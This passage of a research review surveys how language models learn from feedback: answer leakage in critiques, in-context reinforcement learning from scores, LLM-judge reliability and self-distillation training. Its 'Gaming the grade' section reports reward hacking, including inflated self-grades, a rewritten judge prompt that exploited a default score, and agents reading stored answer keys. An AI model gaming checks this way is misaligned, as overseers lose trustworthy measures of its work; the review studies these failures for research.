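Other researchers have tried to close these gaps. *In-Place Feedback* (2025), in which an agent edits the model's earlier answer, uses the same kind of masking. On logic puzzles, it also hides the puzzle from the agent, which makes it harder for the agent to add its own reasoning. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a model to rewrite correct solutions so that they stop before the final step, then searches the results for the answer. Most of the matches were harmless, such as a number that also appeared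 in the problem. The search can also miss leaks, because a solution that stops one step early may leave almost nothing to work out even if it doesn't contain the answer.

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test for hints about images. A second model sees the answer options, with or without the hint, but not the image or the question. If the hint helps it choose correctly, the hint contains the answer in some form. The paper also reports a manual check of 100 hints, none of which revealed the answer. The options-only test would also suit critiques of multiple-choice answers, since a comment on faulty reasoning should be of little help to a model that has not seen the question.

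Outright leaks seem to be uncommon. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compares teachers given no extra information, the answer alone, or the full solution. A language model judged that at most 5% of the teachers' messages leaked information, and that teachers given no extra information leaked least often. But small rates add up over a long exchange. If each message independently had a 5% chance of leaking, the nine messages in a ten-attempt loop would include at least one leak 37% of the time.

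Leaks can also change which kind of feedback appears to work. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026), removing the feedback that gave away answers left the main result intact, but two of the differences between feedback designs were no longer statistically significant. Leaks may have caused those differences, or the smaller sample may have made them harder to detect.

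None of these checks covers the disclosure in RefineBench and the domain-reasoning tasks, where the critic reveals the marking scheme. Whether that counts as a leak depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who asks for a report and then says it should include costs reveals a criterion, and a useful assistant should act on it. But if the test is meant to measure whether a model can work out the requirements itself, the same remark gives away part of the answer.

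## In-context reinforcement learning: numbers with no comments

In-context reinforcement learning gives a model a numerical score after each attempt, with no comment. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest direct case for such scores. In its tests, models usually improved more from scores than from written critiques, in some tasks even when the model graded itself.

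The method is called in-context reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives rewards and updates its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Here the parameters stay fixed, and past attempts and their rewards are added to the prompt.

### The procedure

Each round has four steps:

1. The model receives the task, its earlier attempts with their rewards, and an instruction.
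2. It writes a new attempt.
3. A grader scores the attempt. The grader can be a program, another model, or the same model with a different prompt.
4. The system adds the attempt and its score, with the label "Reward", to the next prompt.

The instruction tells the model either to explore, by writing something completely different from every earlier attempt, or to exploit, by using the earlier attempts to get a higher reward. One version of the method alternates between the two instructions, and another lets the model choose.

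### Fifty attempts at the Game of 24

Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 100 puzzles that involved combining numbers to make 24. It wrote each solution as three steps, each combining two numbers. Under a different prompt, GPT-4.1 also graded each step on whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. It gave 3 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible". A program checked the solutions exactly to measure the final success rate, but GPT-4.1 never received its results.

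| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 6% |
| One long attempt, with retries inside the reasoning | 47% |
| Reflexion | 44% |
| Self-Refine | 47% |
| Best of many independent attempts | 49% |
| Scores, model chooses the instruction | 84% |
| Scores, alternating instructions | 90% |

The score-based method ran for 50 trials, and a puzzle counted as solved if any trial succeeded. Without an exact checker, a user would still have to find the right answer among the 50. The independent attempts had the same advantage, since the exact checker picked out any right answer among them, but they solved only 49% of the puzzles. With 100 puzzles, a gap of 41 points is too large to be due to chance.

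Scoring each step gave more information than a single grade would. In the wrong answer (8 − 6) × 4 + 4, the first step leaves 2, 4 and 4, which can still make 24, so an accurate grader gives it 3. The second step leaves 8 and 4, which cannot make 24, so it gets 0, as does the third. The scores 3, 0, 0 therefore identify the second step as the mistake. In one of the paper's own examples, the model computed 9 + 10 = 19, 19 − 13 = 6 and 6 + 4 = 10. The scores were 3, 3 and 0, and changing the last step to 6 × 4 gives 24.

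As in Xu and colleagues' theory, locating the mistake greatly reduces the search. The first step has at most 36 options, because the four numbers form six pairs and each pair has six possible results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients). The second step has at most 18 options and the third at most 6, so there are at most 3,888 sequences. With a correct score for each step, a blind search needs at most about 60 attempts (36 + 18 + 6).

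Grading was also fairly easy, because only two numbers remain after the second step, and checking whether they make 24 takes at most six calculations. This helps explain why GPT-4.1 could learn from its own scores. It also fits Kamoi and colleagues' finding about answers that a model can check in parts.

### More than the form changed

Song and colleagues describe their comparison with Self-Refine and Reflexion as essentially one between scalar and verbal feedback. But Self-Refine wrote its own comments without receiving the step scores, so it lacked the information about which step had failed.

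Reflexion did use the scores to write its reflections, so its 44% is the more informative comparison. But only the score-based method was told to explore or exploit, and no condition expressed the same ratings in words, such as "the first step works, but the second makes 24 impossible". The experiment shows that step scores can be very useful, but not that numbers are better than words with the same content.

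Song and colleagues also removed parts of the method. Performance fell when they set every reward to 0, kept only the last three attempts, or asked the model only to explore and gave it no rewards. When they kept the rewards and always asked the model to exploit, it did about as well as with the full method. The gain therefore did not come only from trying many different answers. The test with zeros is harder to interpret because it marked good steps as failures instead of just withholding the scores.

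### Writing, science and mathematics

GPT-4.1 had to write a story of four paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence. It then rated the story's coherence from 1 to 10 against a fixed passage. AlpacaEval 2, an automatic judge that corrects for length, compared the stories. Those written using the scores beat Reflexion's in 59% of comparisons, those from a single long attempt in 78%, Self-Refine's in 86% and the best of many independent stories in 94%.

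The last result is odd because the system had picked that story for its high coherence score, yet it did worse against the score-based stories than a single long attempt did. This suggests that the score was a poor way to choose a finished story, although the prompts also differed.

ScienceWorld is a text game in which a model carries out school science experiments. The game awards points for each completed subgoal, up to 100, so the scores come from outside the model. Averaged over 30 tasks, GPT-4.1 mini's best result was 88 with alternating instructions, compared with 83 for Self-Refine, 75 for the best of several independent attempts and 74 for Reflexion.

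Self-Refine and Reflexion had access to the same points as the score-based method, so this is a better test of the form of feedback than the Game of 24. But the score-based method's prompt also included the game's replies to each action, such as "The stove is now activated" or "I'm not sure how to do that". Reflexion carried only its reflections forward, and Self-Refine kept summaries with its comments, so the methods also differed in how much of the record they kept.

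The results on two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, were less one-sided. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and competition | Model alone | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, AIME | 22.5 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, HMMT | 9.1 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning, AIME | 66.6 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning, HMMT | 52.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
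| Llama 4 Maverick, AIME | 17.6 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, HMMT | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Phi-4, AIME | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Phi-4, HMMT | 5.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Scores beat Self-Refine in six of the eight rows, tied in one and lost in one. They beat Reflexion in five and tied in three. With about 30 problems per competition, 3.3 points is one problem, so the loss on AIME and several of the wins are too small to mean much. Phi-4 was also an exception on the writing task, where its Self-Refine stories won 52% of comparisons with its score-based ones.

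The source of the feedback probably also changed. The scores came from a separate reward model designed for problems with known answers. It appears to have compared each attempt with the reference answer, which the model that wrote Self-Refine's critiques did not see.

### Do models use the numbers?

Song and colleagues looked for the effect of rewards inside Qwen3 32B. They randomly labelled stories with a reward of 1 or 10 and measured the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text it draws on. Attention varied with the reward in 29% of the 2,048 heads, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The reward therefore affects the model's attention, but this does not show that it improves the model's answers.

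In another test, GPT-4.1 mini tried to reproduce the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that the model's version contained. The model scored 0.59 after 200 attempts with rewards, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts, 0.45 for Self-Refine and 0.46 for Reflexion. The papers were published after the model's training data ended, so it could not have remembered the abstracts, and the rewards probably guided it. But the measure does not penalise extra words, so a longer abstract can score higher without being a better match.

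Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested more directly whether the number matters by giving models false rewards. On ScienceWorld and two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, Qwen3.5 9B did better with true rewards than in independent attempts, but it also did better with random rewards or none. The model kept most of the gain even when the rewards were reversed, so that the worst attempt looked like the best.

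On the programming tasks, the share of tests passed was 0.5 points higher with true rewards than with random ones on HumanEval+, and 2.8 points higher on MBPP+. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the margins of error allow a benefit of 7 to 10 points, so a useful effect remains possible.

Kwon and colleagues also gave six models fixed sets of earlier programs, with true, random or reversed rewards. Of 360 model-task pairs, 213 showed no improvement over independent attempts. The other 147 improved, but true rewards beat both random and reversed rewards in only 14 of them. This count may understate how useful rewards are, because ties counted against true rewards. If rewards had no effect and there were no ties, true rewards would still come out best in at least a third of the 147 pairs, so many of the comparisons must have been ties.

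The earlier attempts had a much larger effect than their rewards, partly because the model copied them. Qwen3.5 9B reproduced one of the programs in a memory 16% of the time without seeing them and 34% of the time when it saw them. A low reward discouraged copying only slightly. The model reproduced the worst program 0.7% of the time when it had not seen it, 3.1% when shown it without a reward, and 2.5% when shown it with its true low reward. Telling the model to try something different barely helped either.

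A real reinforcement-learning algorithm would respond differently. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, analyse a learner that repeatedly chooses among fixed options. In the simplest case, its preference for an option after t tries is

(c / t) × (total reward from the option − λ × number of times chosen),

where c and λ are positive constants. If λ is 1, two tries that each earn 3 contribute 6 − 2 = 4 to the bracket, and two tries that earn nothing contribute −2. Repeated failure therefore makes an option less attractive. Yu and colleagues prove that a very simple network can learn to apply this rule to rewards in its input, but only after training on examples of the rule. The proof does not cover ordinary language models, and in Kwon and colleagues' tests, seeing a failed program made Qwen3.5 9B more likely to repeat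 it.

The two groups' results may still be compatible. Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models and gave one score for a whole program or game. They did not test the Game of 24, where GPT-4.1 received a score for each step. A score that locates an error may help where an overall grade does not, but neither group compared the two directly. Scores can also help without the model interpreting them. When a program used the scores to choose which earlier attempts to show the model, showing the best ones worked better than showing the worst.

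Kwon and colleagues also ran a rare test of the feedback's form alone, replacing the numbers in ScienceWorld with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". True labels worked about as well as true numbers. Reversing the labels clearly hurt performance, but reversing the numbers did not, so the model seems to have given the words more weight.

### Rewards from a vote, and attempts that cost a lot

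*TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for cases with no grader. For each question, the system finds similar questions without known answers and has the model answer each one eight times. Answers that match the majority get a message saying they are correct. The model then writes feedback on each answer, and the system puts all of this into the prompt for the original question.

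Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 7.9% to 18.8% on AIME 2024 and from 34.8% to 55.3% on AMC, an easier competition. But the method also adds written feedback and chooses the final answer by a vote, so the gain does not measure the effect of rewards alone. More rounds did not always help. Qwen3 8B was less accurate on AMC after six rounds, and after ten, than at the start, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the growing prompt distracting the model.

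Learning from scores takes many attempts, and some tasks allow only a few. In *MDForge* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs that simulate how strongly molecules bind. Each molecule took about two hours on a graphics processor, and each method got five successful trials. One method received a written summary of each completed trial. MDForge also received measurements from each stage of the simulation and critiques from three language models acting as physics experts.

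Each method was scored on how well it ranked new molecules, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation. MDForge scored 0.56 against 0.24 on one task and 0.47 against 0.20 on another, and tied at 0.20 on the third. With the stage measurements but no expert critiques, it scored 0.33, 0.33 and 0. The critiques therefore seem to have helped beyond what the measurements provided, though the tests involved few molecules.

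### How reliable is a model's grade?

The self-grading results depend on a model's ability to score its own work, which requires at least that it give the same answer the same score twice. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran each of three models three times with identical prompts and settings. They measured consistency on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0.8 is usually considered good. When the models judged whether a summary contradicted its source, consistency was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. When they compared conversations, it was 0.27 and 0.56.

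Turning off randomness makes a judge repeatable, but not more accurate. Qwen3 averaged 79.4% accuracy on the summaries in single runs with randomness on and 79.2% with it off. A majority vote over three runs with randomness on reached 80.6%, slightly better than turning it off.

Models also often give different answers the same or similar scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 models graded the two answers in each pair separately. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave the better answer a higher grade in 50% of pairs and an equal grade in another 43%. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27%. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 15 law exam answers only two marks, 3.5 and 7.5, although its written explanations were coherent. In *Judging What We Cannot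 Solve* (2026), two Qwen models gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used the whole scale.

Bunched scores harm a feedback loop more than uniformly harsh ones. If a grader gives every attempt an 8, the model can't learn from the scores which attempts were better, whereas taking 20 points off every answer keeps them in the right order. Girrbach and colleagues reduced ties by averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the score becomes 7.4. This improved average accuracy by up to 5 points in comparisons of answers, but it requires access to the judge's token probabilities.

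A fixed pass mark is more sensitive to the judge's harshness and to the choice of scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that judges' average marks for the same school essays ranged from 30 points above the human marks to 189 below, on a 1,000-point scale. The judges also marked weak essays too high and strong ones too low, although some of this is expected whenever human marks contain errors. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), switching from a five-point scale to a 0–100 scale changed 24% of scores on an instruction-following test and 5% on a mathematics test by more than 10 points out of 100.

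Some older biases have become smaller. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found almost no tendency to prefer longer answers. The correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Position bias varied much more. Each pair appeared in both orders, but the first answer's win rate still differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B.

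Position bias affects comparisons rather than single grades, and repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order does not reveal it. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly consistent verdicts but had a position bias of 12.5 points. The size of the bias can depend on the test. GPT-4o mini had a bias of 4.7 points in Norman and colleagues' study, but it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026).

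### Gaming the grade

A model may learn to raise its score without improving its answer, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking does not explain the Game of 24 result, because an exact program confirmed that the model solved more puzzles. The writing result is less certain, because the stories were compared by an automatic judge that may favor some of the same features as the grader.

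Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed the problem in essay writing. For five rounds, GPT-3.5 graded college application essays, commented on them and revised them. Its scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought that the essays had stopped improving or become worse, except in grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 inflated its scores less. The revisions used both comments and scores, so the experiment does not show which caused the problem.

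The gap between GPT-3.5's scores and human scores depended on what the grader saw of the earlier rounds. When GPT-3.5 graded each essay in a fresh prompt, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and the grader saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Song and colleagues' prompts for grading puzzles and stories contained only the current step or story, which may have prevented a similar gap. Just telling a judge that a text has been revised can change the rating, a problem that *BiasScope* (2026) calls refinement-aware bias.

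An automatic system can also exploit faults in the software around the grader. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable ratings, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. The measured error fell because 3 was closer to the average reference rating than the judge's real ratings had been, so the system kept the broken instructions. Other agents got perfect scores by reading stored answer keys. Wahi recommends keeping such files out of the agents' reach and letting fixed mechanical checks overrule the model's approval.

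## Self-distillation: training on comments instead of rewards alone

A model can also be trained on feedback, so that the effect lasts after the feedback is gone. Most training on mathematics and programming uses one reward per attempt, but several methods from 2025 and 2026 also use comments. A wrong comment can then teach the model a mistake that it later repeats without any feedback.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

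Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common form of reward-only training. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in answers with a negative advantage.

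Suppose a model makes four attempts at the puzzle with 4, 4, 6 and 8, and one is right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. In the wrong attempt (8 − 6) × 4 + 4, the useful first step 8 − 6 gets the same −0.25 as the mistake after it. Working out which parts of an attempt deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem. With only one reward per attempt, the model learns this slowly, because it has to rely on good steps appearing more often in right attempts than in wrong ones.

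A model often learns nothing from hard questions, because if every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is 0. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will fail every attempt in a group of eight 92% of the time. Song and colleagues (not the group that tested scores in the prompt) show that if a fraction ε of attempts succeed, reliably estimating even one component of the update can take about 1/ε attempts.

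### Learning to self-correct from rewards

Rewards alone can still teach a model to correct itself. The best-known example is SCoRe, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2025). The model answers a question, reads a fixed instruction saying that there might be an error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

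Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this. A model can earn full reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, so it learned to stop changing its answers. SCoRe therefore begins by rewarding only the second answer, while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. It then rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and α is a positive constant. If α is 2, a second answer that corrects a mistake earns 1 + 2 = 3, one that stays right earns 1, and one that spoils a right answer earns −2.

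| Model and questions | First answer right | Second answer right | Correction rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, before | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| The same, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, before | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| The same, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

On MATH, a second answer went from losing 11.2 points to gaining 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from corrections. Without the bonus, the gain on MATH was 2.6 points instead of 4.4.

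### Turning a comment into a target for each token

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use comments to assign credit within an attempt. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses one model in two roles:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an attempt.
2. A program runs the attempt and returns feedback, such as an error message.
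3. The teacher, which is the same model with the feedback in its prompt, rereads the attempt and computes new probabilities for each next token. It writes no new answer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The objective, which training makes as small as possible, is

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ stopgrad[ π_θ(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ] ).

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ(· | …) for the probabilities it gives to every possible next token after the text listed.
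- x is the question, f is the feedback, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the attempt before position t.
- KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ p(i) ln(p(i) / q(i)) measures how far the student's probabilities p are from the teacher's probabilities q. It is 0 when they match.
- Σₜ adds this up over all positions in the attempt.
- "stopgrad" holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during the update, so that the teacher does not drift towards the student and ignore the feedback.

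Suppose a model writes a function that averages a list by dividing its sum by its length. Running it on an empty list produces the error "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero". After the function's opening line, the student had given a probability of 0.9 to `return` and 0.1 to `if`. The teacher, which sees the error, gives 0.3 to `return` and 0.7 to `if`, which could begin a check for an empty list. This position adds 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.7), or about 0.79, to the objective. The opening line adds almost nothing because the student and teacher give its tokens nearly the same probabilities. Training therefore changes mainly the token where the repair should start, while GRPO would lower the probability of every token in the failed attempt.

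SDPO uses the pass/fail verdict only to choose which other attempts at the same question it can show the teacher as correct solutions. The verdict does not weight the update, so nothing checks whether the teacher's changes would produce a correct answer.

### Practised problems and new ones

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest programming problems. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with GRPO and to 48.8% with SDPO, which reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. They also varied the teacher's input.

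| Text added to the teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy after 60 steps |
|---|---|
| Error report | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Including the failed attempt in the prompt biased the teacher towards it. In another test, the researchers averaged the token adjustments in each attempt into one number. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helped even when reduced to a scalar.

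These results have a serious weakness because the original experiment used the same problems for training and testing, hiding only half of each problem's unit tests during training. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, trained on half of the problems and kept the rest for testing. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, after 200 training steps.

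| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, practised problems with new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

SDPO had mostly taught the models to solve the problems they trained on. Even on those problems, its lead over GRPO with the two Qwen models disappeared after about 160 steps.

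Hübotter and colleagues used separate test questions for science and tool use, where SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%. When Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the comparison, the two methods were about equal on the subject used for training (66.1% and 67.0%). But training on one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other areas by 7 to 17 percentage points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

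### Practising on a single problem

Overfitting matters much less when the goal is to solve one particular problem. Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO for this purpose. The model made 16 attempts, updated its parameters from the feedback, and tried again. GRPO cannot learn here until an attempt succeeds, because every reward before that is 0.

One experiment used nine very hard programming problems, on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent resampling and 35.6% for a long conversation with the feedback in the prompt. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as either alternative to reach a 22% chance of success, but this comparison leaves out the computation needed to update the model.

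A single piece of feedback was rarely enough. On 78% of the hard problems, the teacher's initial accuracy was zero. SDPO needed 321 attempts to solve one problem that neither alternative solved. The conversation filled the prompt after roughly 800 to 1,000 attempts and had to drop its oldest feedback, whereas SDPO stored what it had learned in the model's parameters.

### A correct solution is not a critique

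In many of these experiments, the teacher is given a correct solution rather than a comment on the attempt. It must then find the mistake while only assigning probabilities. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it can.

They marked the errors in wrong attempts and measured how the teacher's probabilities changed there, compared with correct sentences in the same attempt. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. A useful teacher should have a positive value in the first column, meaning that its probabilities change more at the error, and a negative value in the second, meaning that it makes the student's wrong text less likely.

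| Text shown to the teacher | Reaction at the error | Change in the wrong text's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | −0.17 | +0.11 |
| Critique by the same model | +0.16 | −0.07 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 |

Both critics saw the same correct solution that the teacher saw, so writing a critique made that solution easier to use. The effect was much larger with GPT-5.2, partly because it was a better critic. It pointed close to a real error in 57% to 67% of attempts, compared with about 20% for Qwen3-1.7B.

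Each critique quoted a faulty sentence and gave a reason. The quote mainly helped the teacher react in the right place, and the reason helped it change the text. The −0.62 in the table shrank to −0.16 with the quote alone and to −0.47 with the reason alone. This is one of the few tests that separate locating an error from explaining it, and the explanation did more than repeat the location.

Adhinarta and colleagues went further and gave the teacher the wrong solution. They used a related method, On-Policy Self-Distillation, in which the teacher sees a worked solution and reasons at length, while the student answers without that reasoning. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

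| Solution shown to the teacher | Tested with reasoning on | Tested with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| The problem's own | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| None | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| A different problem's | 65.1% | 33.2% |

Showing the teacher the correct solution helped the student no more than showing an irrelevant one. With reasoning off, the student did worse than when the teacher saw no solution. When the teacher's reasoning was also off, the student's accuracy without reasoning stayed near 20% whichever solution the teacher saw. The student had mainly learned to reason even with its reasoning mode off.

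*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) similarly reports that students improved about equally fast when they trained only on attempts with noisy signals from the teacher. A gain from distillation is therefore weak evidence that the teacher's information was good or that the student used it.

### Three other ways to train on text

Song and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from text feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) trains the teacher as well as the student. Luo and colleagues train what they call a feedback-conditional policy, a model that writes answers to fit a given comment. All three methods also use some scores or verdicts alongside the text.

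| Method | Source of the text | Role of a scalar | Likely effect of wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from text feedback | A much larger model | Weights each revised answer | Revisions that fail become less likely |
| Variational policy distillation | Test reports, successful attempts or self-critiques | Trains the teacher to favour right attempts | The student may copy the teacher's remaining mistakes |
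| Feedback-conditional policy | GPT-5 nano | Selects training answers and positive comments | The model links an answer to a false description |

In the experiments by Song and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered a question, read a critique by the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, and wrote a revision. Training then taught it to give the revision as its first answer. Each revision's weight in training is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If a quarter of the first answers were right, a right revision has a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. When a misleading critique leads to a wrong revision, the negative weight keeps the model from learning that revision. A second version also trains the model to predict the critiques, but nothing filters out the false ones, so the model would learn them as readily as true ones.

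| Questions | Before training | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with the sentence "Your previous answer was correct" or "incorrect", learning from revisions worked less well. The drop cannot be attributed to the loss of the verbal form alone, because the replacement also removed the larger model's information about the problem. Only adding critiques to the prompt during ordinary reinforcement learning did not help. First-answer accuracy on Knights and Knaves was 35.2%, slightly below GRPO without critiques.

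*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a related design. A teacher criticises each wrong attempt, and the student rewrites the part after its last error. Training omits the critique, so the student learns only from text it wrote itself.

SDPO never trains its teacher to interpret feedback. Li and colleagues address this weakness by using the known outcomes to train the teacher to assign, given the feedback, higher probability to right attempts and lower probability to wrong ones. The student then copies the improved teacher, as in SDPO. During training on LiveCodeBench, their teacher became better at separating right attempts from wrong ones, while SDPO's became worse.

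The method scored 49.6% on this test, against 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for GRPO. The test followed SDPO's original set-up, so the result is probably weak evidence of performance on new problems. On science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 78.1% when it learned from critiques of its own failed attempts, compared with 74.9% for SDPO with the same kind of critique.

Luo and colleagues train a model without a reward in the objective. GPT-5 nano comments on an answer, and the model learns to produce that answer given the question and the comment. A user can then ask for a good answer by putting a favourable comment in the prompt. The model solved 68.5% of MATH-500 problems with a favourable comment and only 17.1% with an unfavourable one. The researchers still used scores outside the objective, balancing the first training set by correctness and choosing the favourable comments by GPT-5 nano's scores.

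This experiment comes unusually close to comparing comments and scores directly, because GPT-5 nano wrote each comment and score together. A GRPO baseline learned from the scores. After further rounds of practice, the model trained on comments averaged 38.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, and the one trained on scores averaged 38.4%. The training algorithms also differed, but there is no sign that training on comments worked better. With vague comments in the style of an ordinary user, the model scored 2.5 points lower than with comments in the style of a professional reviewer.

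Verbal feedback may have a larger advantage over scores on tasks with many steps. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to predict in words what will follow from an action, and used its comments to improve a customer-service agent. A scalar critic predicted success better, explaining 41% of the variation in outcomes on retail tasks, compared with 33% for scores derived from the verbal critiques. Yet with QwQ-32B, the agent trained on critiques completed 56% of these tasks, compared with 52% for the better of two reward-only methods. Training on critiques had no advantage on single-step mathematics problems.

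### When the text teaches the wrong lesson

Rewards and comments tend to fail in different ways. A reward from a sound checker is noisy but right on average, so more attempts make it more reliable. A teacher's signal can be very consistent but wrong, and more attempts do not correct the error.

Adhinarta and colleagues measured the direction and noise of each method's updates. They compared the direction of each method's first update to a model with the direction that would raise the model's reward on new programming problems. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and −1 means the opposite. For Qwen3-8B, the similarity was 0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. On two other models, SDPO's similarity was close to zero and below GRPO's. But the noise in the self-distillation updates was at most 0.05, compared with 1.97 to 4.11 for GRPO. Xu and colleagues' guarantees for learning from language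 feedback do not cover systematic errors in direction.

Correct text can cause this too. A teacher that sees the solution rarely needs to write "wait" or "hmm", so the student learns to sound certain without having the solution. Hübotter and colleagues counted shorter answers as a benefit, and in one chemistry example SDPO's answer had 764 tokens, compared with 5,549 for GRPO's. On harder problems, losing this hesitation hurts performance. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that one version of SDPO reduced a reasoning model's performance on AIME 2024 by about 40%. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), the score of a model with no prior instruction training fell to zero within 20 steps.

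Luo and colleagues saw a similar effect with comments that praised short answers. The model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for them, and shortened them again, until training became unstable. Removing comments about length solved the problem.

Li and colleagues found that training the teacher delayed the collapse in mathematics but did not prevent it, and GRPO still worked better there. They suggest that imprecise feedback keeps the student close to wrong intermediate steps, whereas a reward for the final answer lets it try a different approach. They did not test this explanation by corrupting the feedback.

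Combining the two signals has had mixed results as a remedy. Hübotter and colleagues weighted GRPO's advantage at 0.9 and SDPO's at 0.1. The mixture clearly beat SDPO alone on the weak Qwen3-0.6B, which interprets feedback less reliably, but did slightly worse than SDPO alone on Qwen3-8B. That comparison used the original programming test, so it doesn't show whether the reward would also protect the larger model on new problems.
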